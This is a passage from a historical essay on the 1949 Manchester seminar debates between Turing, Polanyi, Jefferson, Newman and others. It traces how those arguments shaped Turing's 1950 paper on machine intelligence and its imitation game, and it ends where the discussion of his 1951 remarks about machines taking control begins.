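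Turing's 1939 paper comes surprisingly close to what Polanyi said in 1949, and Polanyi recognised this. In 1958 he cited the paper as foreshadowing Turing's contribution to the seminar, and Blum thinks Polanyi valued it above Turing's famous 1950 paper. Cooper goes further and reads the 1939 paper as treating intuition as a feature of human minds that exceeds what a clever program can do.

The mathematics shows that no single machine makes all the right choices, but it does not settle whether a person could. Turing told Newman that one of these logics would be convincing only if its notation was "rather simple", and there are only so many simple notations. A mathematician will accept a finite number of Gödel sentences in a lifetime, and for any finite list there is some machine that prints it, so accepting such sentences could not prove that people are not machines. Welch, in *Some Reflections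 on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the results of the 1939 paper equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to Turing, which seems fair. By 1947 Turing had stopped asking how a mathematician manages to be right every time, and was content with a machine that was sometimes wrong.

### Could a machine have written Gödel's paper?

Newman did not think his rule settled the matter. He wanted experiments to test "a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new". Blum takes this as Newman granting that machines can do nothing new. More likely, he was describing what Polanyi's side would have to believe, since he would have had little reason to test something he had already granted. Gonçalves reads the remark as turning the discussion from Gödel back to Lovelace and Hartree, and to whether a machine can originate anything.

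Newman then said the interesting question was whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper. Writing out another Gödel sentence is drudgery once somebody has the method, but in 1930 nobody had it. Gödel had to think of turning formulas into numbers, notice that this let arithmetic describe its own proofs, and rebuild the Liar paradox with "provable" in place of "true". Newman said this seemed to require "an original set of syntheses".

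In a trivial sense the answer is yes. Gödel's proof is ordinary mathematics that can be written out in a formal system, so a machine that lists every proof in that system will eventually print it, among an immense number of worthless ones. Newman must have meant a machine that would find the proof in a reasonable time and pick it out as worth having. Turing had left this ability out of his 1939 paper, where he set aside, in a footnote quoted by Blum, "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others".

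Newman's question is better than Polanyi's because people can test it and the result could go against either side. A machine that had read any logic written after 1930 could just repeat what Gödel did, so a fair test would have to give it only what Gödel had to work with.

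## The Manchester seminar of 27 October 1949 and the December evening

Newman opened the discussion on 27 October by answering Polanyi's paper on Gödel, but that argument takes up only a few lines of the surviving notes. Most of the rest is about how the brain works and whether anyone could write out the rules of a mind.

### The notes and their gaps

An unidentified member of the Philosophy Department took the notes and headed them "Rough draft". Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, describes a five-page typescript, which he had from Wolfe Mays. That is short for a meeting that had already run for one session before it resumed at 6.40 p.m., and the note-taker recorded only five remarks from before the break. Six later remarks have a row of dots in place of the speaker's name, and a man from the research side of the chemical company ICI appears as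 "Hewell (?)". Mays was there, but no remark appears under his name. "Neumann" is Bernhard Neumann, another Manchester mathematician, and not a misspelling of Newman.

Some of the wording is doubtful too. In the transcript that Copeland edited, published under the names of Turing and others, Turing says that a machine "may be bad with incompatibles", which concedes a weakness. Blum worked from Polanyi's copy in Chicago, where the word is clearly "bed", and passes on a suggestion that the typist meant "fed". Turing would then only be describing a machine that has received conflicting data, which seems likelier because he goes on to explain how it would cope.

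A more serious slip has Polanyi trying to "identify" the rules of logic with the rules of our own behaviour, and adding in the same sentence that they are quite different. Blum thinks Polanyi was accusing Turing of identifying them. This must be right, or nearly so, since Polanyi had distinguished them throughout his paper.

Gonçalves names Polanyi first among the organisers, perhaps because Polanyi's paper opened the meeting. But the note-taker called it "the Philosophy Seminar", and Emmet headed the philosophy department for more than twenty years, according to the University of Manchester's *The Dorothy Emmet Lectures*. It is probably best to say that Emmet held the seminar, Polanyi led the session before the break, and Emmet chaired the session after it.

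In *Account of the Henry display talk of 05/05/2017*, O'Hanrahan (2017), the daughter of the philosopher Desmond Henry, reports a former neighbour's recollection that Henry had organised the seminar where Turing first presented his test. A friend then found a passage by the historian Margaret Boden as written evidence for this, but it names Emmet, Mays and Polanyi, not Henry. Boden also wrote that Turing persuaded none of the philosophers, which is consistent with the notes, where nobody changes sides.

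### Purposes, brain waves and crude models

After the break Emmet proposed three topics: the analogy between machines and brains, the physiology, and whether there are limits to the kinds of operation a machine can perform. Someone also asked whether one could "put a purpose into a machine". Turing thought this could be done by trial and error, and he defined purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". He presumably meant a machine that would keep whatever had worked, like the one he had trained in 1948 with pain and pleasure signals.

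Mays later objected, in a comment that Blum quotes, that a goal-seeking device has a purpose only because a person programmed one into it. This is Hartree's objection applied to purposes instead of thoughts. It does little to weaken Turing's answer, since the question was whether people could put a purpose into a machine. It is a stronger objection to the claim that the purpose would then be the machine's own, though we do say that a sheepdog is trying to pen the sheep even though it got that aim from a shepherd.

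Young then complained that none of his collaborations had helped him to ask the right questions. He pointed out that a physiologist starts with a system he did not make, whereas people had made the mechanical brain. Physiologists stimulate points in a brain and see what happens, and he asked whether the "mechanicians" did the same. Newman suggested treating the computer as if nobody knew how it worked, finding out its design from outside, and then trying the same methods on the brain. An unnamed speaker agreed that one could apply impulses to the machine too. Newman's proposal was sensible because the investigators could check their conclusions against the computer's known design, which they could not do with the brain.

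Young and Jefferson disagreed about the electroencephalogram, or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Jefferson did not think it was much use. He said that electrodes on an exposed brain gave no better trace than electrodes outside the skull, and that blood sugar and much else affected the result, so one could never be sure that a subject was normal. He added that the trace stops if a man has to multiply 13 by 17. Young thought the method suited large groups of cells, and that it would be useful to compare one person with another, or one animal with another.

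They had even more trouble with memory. Young argued that particular cells store memories, citing his octopus, which after surgery forgot a trick within minutes. Newman asked whether this supported a store of electrical charges like the one in the Manchester machine. Hewell replied with a theory of the American neurologist Warren McCulloch, in which current leaks into established circuits and so "reminds" the brain, but Young rejected it on clinical grounds. Jefferson said that nobody knew where the stores were, and that memory survives the loss of part of the brain. Young then said that storage seemed to be in the whole brain rather than any one part, which is hard to reconcile with his octopus evidence. Newman insisted that there must be some limit to how much one could cut away. Jefferson agreed, but asked what the last remaining cells had been doing in the meantime.

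The two people who knew most about brains therefore could not say how a brain stores anything. This was awkward both for Jefferson, who in June had been confident that no mechanism could do what a mind does, and for anyone who hoped to build a thinking machine by copying the brain.

In reply, Newman proposed beginning with a model that everyone knew to be false. The early atomists had pictured atoms as billiard balls, which was "obviously wrong" but gave them somewhere to start. Young and Jefferson both agreed, and Newman added that one can at least eliminate a crude model, unlike a vague idea. He more likely meant a crude model of memory, since the conversation just before was about where memories are stored. Blum takes the wrong hypothesis to be that the mind is a machine, which would make this a large concession from Turing's main ally.

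Polanyi asked how anyone could make a model of seeing in depth. Somebody replied that a model only has to guide the next hypothesis and need not resemble the real thing. Newman compared models to the tables geneticists use for heredity, which share a logical pattern with the animals without looking like them, and said that a model is not an explanation. Polanyi asked again whether one could derive seeing in depth from such a model. Newman said that in making a model they assumed some quantitative solution was possible and left the rest out. Polanyi presumably thought Newman had left out the part that needed explaining. Jefferson objected, more practically, that many models were not worth making because one already knew what they would do. Young granted this as a matter of logic, but said that one learns a great deal from them "intuitively".

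### A machine that goes back over its steps

Hewell next brought up choice, which he took to mean accepting one of several incompatible actions and inhibiting the others. Turing said that random operation can become regular once some tendency has begun to prevail. He then described a machine that reaches a contradiction and has a mechanism "to go back and look at things which led to the contradiction".

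Jefferson thought this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings do that kind of thing. Turing said that mathematicians do. There was a murmur in the room of "are mathematicians human beings?"

It was a good joke, but Turing's answer was also correct. A mathematician who derives both a statement and its negation knows that an earlier step is wrong and works back to find it. People do the same when two witnesses disagree or a household account does not balance. Jefferson may have meant that most people live comfortably with contradictory beliefs, which is true. But then the machine would differ from most people by being more careful, and that is an odd reason to deny that it thinks.

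The mechanism also bears on Polanyi's paper, which had assumed a machine that never goes wrong. People asked Turing for details, but the note-taker did not record any. Newman said Turing's example was more about lines of conduct than about logic alone. Turing agreed to return to the point, and said he was thinking of a machine that takes a problem as its objective and works on it by rules distinct from that objective.

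Emmet then said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Turing answered with the example of doing an addition sum on a blackboard. He could work towards the solution consciously or by routine, and in either case his nerve cells would be operating the whole time without his being aware of them. He said that people should keep the method separate from the neural mechanism.

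The note-taker seems to have merged two contrasts here, one between deliberate and habitual addition and one between a method and the nerves that carry it out. The second matters more. If Turing's nerves follow rules of their own while he consciously adds, then the fact that a machine's circuits only follow rules does not settle whether anything conscious is going on. Emmet could have pointed out that Turing knew he was conscious of the sum, and that nobody had any such knowledge about a computer.

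### "A machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not"

Polanyi thought Turing was suggesting that people could ultimately specify even the "semantic function", Polanyi's name for the mind's grasp of what symbols mean. He objected that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not".

Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said it would be impossible to find the program inserted into "quite a simple machine", and that we are in the same position with the brain. He added, "The conclusion that the mind is unspecifiable does not follow." This sentence is so faint on the copy Hodges reproduces that he writes it out separately.

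Polanyi answered that one cannot decide logical problems by empirical methods. He said that specifying the mind's operations in the terms we use does not amount to specifying the mind, because any specification of the mind implies elements that are unspecified and, to that extent, unspecifiable. Turing took this to mean that "my mind as I know it cannot be compared to a machine". Polanyi said that to accept someone as a person is to accept unspecified functions. One of the unnamed speakers asked why nobody could discover a machine's program, but the conversation returned to memory, and any explanation Turing gave is lost.

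Suppose someone writes a very short program that makes the 1949 prototype answer 1 to a single 40-digit binary number and 0 to all the others. Until someone entered that number, the machine would look like one that always answers 0. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-digit binary numbers, so a person who could only enter numbers and read the answers might need more than 60 years to find the exception, even if the machine tested a number with every instruction, at about 550 instructions a second.

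Turing's "impossible" therefore holds for somebody watching from outside. An engineer who could open the machine might read the program off the storage tubes, provided that he knew the code. Nobody knew the brain's code, and Young had just explained that physiologists did not even know what to measure. In mid-1951 Turing was still worried about finding the right program. He told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley, in a letter that Gonçalves prints, that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do would fail. But he thought it possible that people would have enough storage and "just won't find an appropriate programme".

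His example shows that a program can exist even if no observer can discover it, so the failure to find rules for the mind does not prove that there are none. But it gives no reason to think that the mind has a program. Polanyi could also reply that somebody wrote the machine's program and could produce it on request, whereas nobody ever wrote a program for a mind. That reply works for the machines of 1949, but less well for the learning machine that Turing wanted, which would rewrite its own program.

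Mays thought that Turing had missed the point. In another comment that Blum quotes, Mays wrote that Turing was "obviously here identifying the mind with the brain", and that Polanyi had called only the mind unspecifiable, not the elements of the brain. Turing did begin with the mind, turn to the brain, and end with a conclusion about the mind. But "identifying" is too strong. In Turing's comparison, the brain corresponds to the machine, and the mind, if it corresponds to anything, corresponds to the program, which is not the same thing as the machine it runs in. Turing had also just asked people to keep a conscious method separate from the neural mechanism beneath it.

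Mays was right about a narrower point. Turing assumed that a complete account of what the brain does would leave nothing about the mind to specify, and Polanyi denied this. He thought minds were unspecifiable because a specification, like a formal system, needs a person who understands it and cannot include this understanding. In 1952, as Blum quotes him, he called a machine "an interpretation of an observed mind and not of an observing mind". If that was already his reason in 1949, better physiology would not have changed his mind, and Turing had answered an argument that Polanyi was not making.

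But Polanyi's own argument has a gap. A physiologist who describes digestion also relies on an understanding that the description leaves out, and nobody concludes that digestion is unspecifiable. It follows only that people who describe something cannot include everything about their own act of describing it. One person might still be able to specify another person's mind completely. Polanyi's last remark suggests he would have said that doing so means ceasing to treat the other as a person. That may be true, but it is a claim about how we ought to regard people, and a machine could do everything a person does whether or not we regarded it as one.

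In his remark about "my mind as I know it", Turing was probably restating Polanyi's view, not making a concession. The remark moves the dispute to what each of us knows of our own mind from the inside, which is close to what Emmet had said about consciousness and what Jefferson had said in June about feeling.

The meeting ended with Turing and Young discussing nerve cells. Turing suggested that a machine containing models of neurons might help with the problem of memory, and asked what they could use as model cells. Young drew star-shaped arrangements of cells. Hodges connects this exchange with Turing's later work on morphogenesis, or how living things acquire their shape.

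There is no mention in the notes of danger from machines, rivalry with them or control by them. A reader of *The Times* had brought up hostile machines four months earlier, so the speakers could have known of the idea. They discussed giving a machine a purpose, and later a machine whose program nobody could discover. A machine of both kinds might well be hard to control, but nobody is recorded as making that connection. The notes are too thin to prove that the subject never came up, but the note-taker recorded a joke about mathematicians and would probably have recorded a warning that machines might take over.

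### A few days before Christmas

At least some of the same people met again in December. The evidence is a Christmas note to McCulloch, printed in *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, from Jules Yule Bogue, who ran ICI's drugs division and was a neighbour of Newman's. Bogue wrote that "a few days ago we had an amusing evening discussion", and listed Turing (whom he spelled "Thuring"), Williams, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson, Young and himself. He thought an electronic analyser and a digital computer "might have sorted the arguments out a bit".

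McCulloch was a natural person to tell. He said in 1948 that he and his colleague Walter Pitts had been "treating the brain as a Turing machine", and he sought Turing out on a visit to England in 1949 (Husbands and Holland, 2012, *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*). Bogue may even be the "Hewell" of the October seminar, though this is only a guess. Both men worked for ICI and knew McCulloch's ideas, and a note-taker could have misheard "Yule" as "Hewell".

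Gonçalves treats the December evening as a second session of the philosophy seminar. But Bogue did not write that it took place in the Philosophy Department, and his list does not include Emmet. Gonçalves connects the evening with the department on the basis of a letter that Jefferson wrote after Turing's death, which Lyn Irvine quotes in her foreword to Sara Turing's *Alan M. Turing*.

Jefferson remembered that Turing came to his house late one evening to talk to him and Young, after a meeting in the Philosophy Department that Professor Emmet had arranged. Turing had cycled there hungry through the rain, with "an inadequate cape and no hat". After midnight he rode about five miles home "through the same winter's rain", refusing all help and apparently unable to see why anyone was concerned. It seemed to Jefferson that Turing lived in "a different and (I add diffidently, my impression) slightly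 inhuman world".

Gonçalves argues that 27 October is in autumn, so a night of winter rain must belong to the December meeting. This argument depends heavily on one adjective in a letter written at least four and a half years later, and a wet night in late October can feel like winter in Manchester. Everything else Jefferson mentioned fits October at least as well, since that meeting was certainly in the Philosophy Department, Emmet had arranged it, and Young was there. The visit could have followed either meeting.

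Gonçalves also mistakenly says that the October notes show no exchange between Turing and Jefferson, and concludes from this that their liveliest exchanges must have come in December. In October Jefferson asked whether human beings go back over their contradictions, and Turing told him that mathematicians do. They may have had another exchange before the break, when Jefferson said he would admit that breathing was mechanical but not the mind. The next remark in the notes is Turing's, that one can "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason.

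These exchanges are short and neither touches on sonnets or feelings, so Gonçalves may still be right that the two men argued at greater length on another night. A conversation at Jefferson's house that lasted past midnight would have given them time. Gonçalves suggests that Jefferson handed over an offprint of the Lister Oration that evening. Turing owned one and marked passages in it, but nobody has found out when he received it. Jefferson's letter describes the rain, the cape and the ride home, but not what Turing said.

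## Turing's 1950 paper as a reply to his Manchester critics

Turing wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* within a few months of the Manchester meetings. Gonçalves finds that *Mind* had accepted it by the summer of 1950, and puts its submission between late 1949 and early 1950. Copeland quotes a recollection by Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, who remembered Turing reading parts of the paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy called the paper "propaganda", meant to make philosophers, mathematicians and scientists take machine intelligence seriously. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and spent nearly half of the paper answering other people's objections.

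### The imitation game

Turing first described the game with three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man (A) and a woman (B), sends both typed questions, and has to work out which is which. A tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. If asked about the length of his hair, he might answer that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. B tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took A's part, and whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. He offered these questions in place of "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

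Copeland uses the game between a man and a woman as the standard for the machine. On his reading, a machine playing A does well enough if interrogators choose wrongly at least as often as they do when a man plays A, for example in 30 games out of 100. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts the same scoring. Turing's best-known figures are a forecast rather than a pass mark, since he was stating his belief that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

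Turing accepted that a machine might think, but so differently from a man that it would fail the imitation game. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. Failing the test therefore does not show that a machine cannot think.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the slip, but it was probably deliberate, because he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

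### Which objections came from the quarrel

In his 1950 paper, Turing answered nine objections. He quoted Jefferson and Hartree by name but never mentioned Polanyi, so any connection with Polanyi has to be inferred from how closely the arguments match.

| Objection in the 1950 paper | Nearest critic | Had Turing answered it by 1948? |
|---|---|---|
| Theological: only a being with a soul can think | Nobody named, though Jefferson and Trethowan had raised religion | In part |
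| "Heads in the sand": the consequences would be too dreadful | Nobody named | Yes |
| Mathematical: Gödel's theorem and similar results limit machines | Polanyi | Yes |
| Consciousness: a machine feels nothing | Jefferson, quoted | No |
| Various disabilities: a machine will never do X | Jefferson, in part | In part |
| Lady Lovelace: a machine originates nothing | Hartree, quoted | Yes |
| Continuity: the nervous system does not work in separate steps | Jefferson | Only in passing |
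| Informality: no set of rules covers all that people do | Polanyi | No |
| Extra-sensory perception: people may be telepathic | Nobody at Manchester | No |

Turing had dealt with some form of five of the paper's nine objections in his 1948 report, before the quarrel began. Of the other four, he seems to have thought of the telepathy objection himself. He considered the evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" and proposed putting the players in a telepathy-proof room. The other three objections, from consciousness, continuity and informality, closely match what Jefferson and Polanyi had argued in 1949 and are the best evidence that the quarrel shaped the paper. The "heads in the sand" objection, which bears most directly on Turing's 1951 remarks about machines taking control, is one of the five from 1948.

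### The reply to Jefferson

Turing quoted Jefferson's sonnet passage in full and answered it roughly as follows:

1. Jefferson seems to deny that any performance could show that a machine thinks.
2. In its most extreme form, this means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine.
3. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man.
4. This is solipsism, the view that each of us can be certain only of our own mind. Turing granted that it "may be the most logical view to hold", but it makes discussion difficult, because A will believe that only A thinks while B believes the opposite.
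5. To avoid arguing about this for ever, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist and thought he would probably accept the imitation game as a test. But Jefferson could have replied that other people's bodies, unlike a rack of valves, are like his own. Turing did not discuss this reply and instead tried to show how much we might learn from a performance.

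Turing left out player B and imagined an oral examination of the kind teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The witness has supposedly written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the witness to agree that Dickens's Mr Pickwick is in a way a reminder of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day rather than a special one like Christmas.

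To give these answers, the witness must know about metre, flattery, a novel and the ordinary use of words, and must follow where the examiner is going. A machine could not keep this up by choosing symbols by chance or by playing a recording of somebody reading a sonnet, which is what Turing took Jefferson to mean by "an easy contrivance". The examination therefore meets Jefferson's demand for a sonnet that is not a "chance fall of symbols". It also gives a sensible meaning to his demand that the machine "know that it had written it", since a machine that can defend its choice of words knows its poem in the way examiners care about.

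Turing set aside Jefferson's demand that a machine write from "thoughts and emotions felt". The witness in Turing's sample dialogue knows that people dislike being compared to a winter's day, but it could know this without ever having felt flattered or hurt. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his own question. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine could play the imitation game well, but Jefferson had set conditions for agreeing that machine equals brain, and a machine could win the game without meeting all of them.

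Turing listed, under "various disabilities", other things that people said a machine would never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, had one narrow purpose and could store very little. He said English children reason in the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Gonçalves says Turing thought a machine could fall in love, but this goes beyond the text, since Turing criticised the reasoning behind the whole list and did not return to love. Turing's paper covers love and sonnets, two of the three fantasies in the *British Medical Journal*'s editorial, but his list of supposed disabilities does not include the third, ruling.

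Jefferson had also argued from the physiology of the nerve impulse, and Turing conceded most of the facts. He agreed that the nervous system does not move between separate states, and that its chemistry is at least as important as its electricity. His argument did not depend on brains and computers both using electricity, because a computer could work without it, as Babbage's plan for an entirely mechanical one showed.

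Turing replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. If asked for the value of π, it gives a slightly inexact answer. A digital computer cannot predict that answer exactly, but it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of choosing 3.14. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The example shows that working in separate steps need not reveal a machine's identity in the game. It does not address the possibility that feeling requires the actual chemicals.

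### Polanyi and Hartree

In 1947 and 1948 Turing had answered the argument from Gödel by saying that an intelligent machine may make mistakes. He repeated this in 1950 and added that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. He also argued that a person who asks a machine a question it cannot answer has beaten only that machine, so there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines". Another machine might be cleverer than that person, and so on. This resembles the exchange with Polanyi, in which Newman had said that a machine could produce the new Gödel sentences by rule.

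Turing also distinguished two kinds of mistake. A machine makes an "error of functioning" when a part fails, and an "error of conclusion" when it works perfectly but prints something false, such as 0 = 1. Polanyi's imaginary machine that never goes wrong is free only of errors of functioning, so it could still guess, reason badly and draw false conclusions.

The "argument from informality of behaviour" starts from a premise Turing accepted: nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver may have a rule for red lights and a rule for green ones, and then meet a signal that shows both. The argument concludes that people are not machines. Turing replied that it confuses "rules of conduct", which people know and act on, with "laws of behaviour", such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", which apply to people's bodies whether they know them or not. The absence of complete rules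 of conduct does not show that there are no complete laws of behaviour.

According to the notes of the October seminar, Polanyi drew a similar distinction, between following rules you know nothing about and following rules you know about. Turing may therefore have turned Polanyi's own distinction against him. But Turing may have met the argument elsewhere, since he had taken part in similar debates at Cambridge before and after the war, as Gonçalves points out.

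Turing also gave an example to support his seminar remark about a simple machine whose program could not be discovered. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the answer to an untried number. An observer who tried one number every two seconds for a thousand years would cover about 16 billion of the 10 million billion possible numbers. Failing to find the laws of human behaviour is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

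Turing quoted Hartree's concession that engineers might one day build equipment that could learn, and declared himself "in thorough agreement". His agreement depended on a generous reading of Hartree's remark that the machines built or projected "at the time" did not seem to have this ability. Turing took this to mean Lovelace's time, but Hartree more likely meant the computers of the 1940s, and on that point they disagreed. Turing added that Babbage's engine was universal, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any digital machine that learns.

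He also pointed out that people misquote Lovelace by adding the word "only", so that she says a machine can only do what we order it to do. He answered the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone by writing that machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had hurriedly worked out what to expect. He thought the claim came from assuming that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. This is a good reply to Hartree's inference that people must do all the thinking beforehand.

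Turing's fuller answer was again a learning machine. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He wrote that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Lyn Irvine had found this prospect disturbing when Turing talked about it in private. In the paper he called the teacher's ignorance "an important feature" of learning machines, and he did not discuss what a teacher should do if the predictions failed.

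### The marked offprint

Turing's copy of Jefferson's oration is now at King's College, Cambridge. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, reports two heavy lines in its margins. One, in coloured pencil, is beside the sonnet passage. The other is beside Jefferson's summary of Descartes's argument about parrots and talking machines, and whoever drew it pressed so hard that the dent goes through five pages.

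According to Abramson, the archive attributes the marks to Turing. This is probably right, but a line in a margin has no handwriting to compare, and Gandy had the offprint before it came to the archive in 1996. The 1950 paper provides some independent support, because Turing's quotation ends with the journal's wording, "angry or depressed", rather than that of *The Times*, so he must have worked from the journal's text.

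The catalogue entry for *The mind of mechanical man* lists a second offprint in the same envelope, Jefferson's article on Descartes and the soul, published in September 1949. If Jefferson gave Turing both at once, he did so that autumn or later, when the two men were meeting to argue. But Turing could have received them separately.

Abramson concludes that Descartes's test at least helped Turing settle his own idea, and may have given him the whole of it. We can't tell which from the marks, but they make it very likely that Turing had read the claim that conversation would expose any machine before he finished the paper. His phrase "parrot fashion" may echo the marked passage, though teachers also used the phrase.

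### From chess to conversation

Gonçalves argues that the critics made Turing change his test. On this account, Turing was still relying on chess in October 1949, when Polanyi dismissed it as a game whose rules people can fully specify. Jefferson's oration led him to speech and poetry instead. Turing replaced a test he could have carried out with one he could only imagine, because he wanted to persuade people who were not impressed by chess.

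The evidence about chess is thin. It comes from Polanyi's 1958 book, which describes Turing's contribution to the seminar and then remarks that a machine can play "a routine game of chess". Polanyi did not write that Turing brought up chess in 1949, or that he answered Turing at the time. The notes of the seminar do not mention chess or a test. Gonçalves himself thinks it unlikely that the note-taker would have left out a discussion of a test, and the same reasoning makes an unrecorded exchange about chess unlikely. The two men could have discussed chess in December, but no notes of that evening are known.

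Turing's 1948 report is a more serious difficulty, because in it he had already compared a hidden person with a hidden machine and treated language as a more human ability than chess. In the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, Hodges therefore recommends reading the 1950 paper as the successor to the 1947 lecture and the 1948 report, though he accepts that the objections in it broadly reflect the discussions of 1949.

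A change of purpose could explain the switch without Polanyi's influence. In 1948 Turing was choosing work for a machine that people might soon have, whereas in 1950 he was asking what "imaginable" computers could do. Cost therefore no longer mattered, and typed questions could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". He also kept chess in the 1950 paper. One of his sample questions is a chess problem, and at the end he recommended both teaching machines an abstract activity such as chess and teaching them English.

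Still, the arguments at Manchester are the obvious explanation for why Turing wanted a test that would impress philosophers. Gonçalves quotes Hodges's statement that Polanyi encouraged Turing to publish his views, and Swinton's that "Jefferson's obtuseness" provoked the test, though Gonçalves notes that Swinton gave no reasons. Swinton's claim fits the oral examination very well, since its subject is a sonnet and Turing addressed it to Jefferson by name. It fits the game as a whole less well, because Turing already had the idea of hidden players and a high opinion of language before he argued with any of the critics at Manchester. The critics probably led him to write when he did and for the readers he chose.

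### Why a man and a woman?

Gonçalves also thinks the game's use of gender answers Jefferson's remarks about sex hormones and the disappointed tortoise. In the game, Turing placed a real woman beside an impostor and asked whether anyone could tell which was which. If a machine could learn to pass for a woman without hormones, hormones would not be necessary for behaving like one.

This reading is ingenious, and it explains why the two players compete side by side, which they did not do in the 1948 chess test. But Turing never mentioned hormones or tortoises in the paper. He answered Jefferson openly elsewhere, naming him and quoting him at length, so it would be odd to hide this reply. Gonçalves adds that Turing, as a homosexual man, must have been sure that hormones do not determine such behaviour, but this is a guess about his beliefs.

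In his biography, Hodges calls the gender game a "red herring", because a man who wins it has not become a woman, whereas Turing wanted to say that a machine that successfully imitates intelligence *is* intelligent. Copeland answers that the game provides the rate of mistakes against which people can measure the machine. He does not believe that the machine has to pass for a woman in particular, since Turing gave B's part to a man later in the paper.

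Copeland's explanation is the best supported, because Turing did ask whether the interrogator would go wrong "as often". But it does not explain why Turing chose gender, since a young man pretending to be old would also have provided a score. The choice may simply have come from a parlour game. Gonçalves himself points to *Twenty Questions*, a guessing game that the BBC had broadcast since 1947 and that Turing mentioned in the paper. It remains possible, but unproved, that Turing chose gender in reply to Jefferson's remarks about hormones.

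Gonçalves's *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* uses this history to defend the test against modern critics, who complain that Turing described it inconsistently and encouraged trickery. Gonçalves argues that the different versions were concessions to different opponents, and that people have confused Turing's test with ELIZA, a 1966 program. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA and gave it prepared prompts to see whether people would credit it with intelligence. Turing wanted a machine that learned, and Gonçalves says Turing excluded any machine built specially to pass. He adds that language models can now pass the test.

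He is right that learning was central to Turing's plan, but the exclusion is too strong. Turing wrote that a machine would pick up human fallibility through learning, without special coaching, but he had also written that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would deliberately make mistakes to confuse the interrogator. Turing noticed the tension and told readers to reconcile the two passages.

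### "Heads in the Sand"

The second objection in the paper is that the consequences of machines thinking would be "too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing said that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects "most of us who think about it at all". He wrote that we like to think of man as superior to other creatures, and would most like a proof that this superiority is *necessary*, because man could then never lose "his commanding position". He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it.

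Turing had said much of this in 1948, when he wrote that intellectual people had "more to lose" from rivals, so the remark cannot have begun as a gibe at Jefferson or Polanyi. By 1950, though, he had met several people it fitted, and he was publishing it in a journal for philosophers. It may well explain why people resist the idea, but it does not count against their arguments, which could be sound whatever their motives.

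The phrase "commanding position" is new in the 1950 paper. In 1948 Turing had written about rivals and about another species superseding us. The phrase may mean only the highest rank, which people could lose to cleverer machines without having to obey them, or it may mean actual command. Turing did not say which he meant. He was describing what other people feared, and he did not predict that it would happen.

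Turing also did not say that his critics were wrong to fear thinking machines. By his account, the danger disappears only if humans are necessarily superior, and the rest of the paper argues that nobody has shown this. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate", perhaps to be found in the transmigration of souls. The joke may be that a soul could always move into whatever creature came out on top. People usually offer consolation for a loss that has happened or is likely to happen.

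Near the end of the paper, Turing wrote that "we may hope" machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields. As in 1948, he did not consider whether people who dread the consequences should build such machines.

The bibliography begins with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing misdated the novel to 1865 and listed the three chapters that make up "The Book of the Machines", but he did not mention Butler in the text. Trethowan had used the novel against him in *The Times* the year before, and according to Gonçalves the *British Medical Journal*'s editorial had invoked it too. Turing may have added it as a reply to them, but *Erewhon* was well known, and he could have read it long before. The chapters argue at length that machines might come to rule people, and Turing did not say in the paper whether he agreed.

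## How much of the 1951 takeover remarks came from the quarrel

Turing made his predictions about machines surpassing people in two talks. In a BBC broadcast of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do. In a lecture of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that people would have to expect machines to take control. He predicted control only in the lecture, which matters for the origin of the remarks because before June 1949 he had voiced the main themes of the broadcast but had not mentioned machines taking control.

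### A talk on the Third Programme

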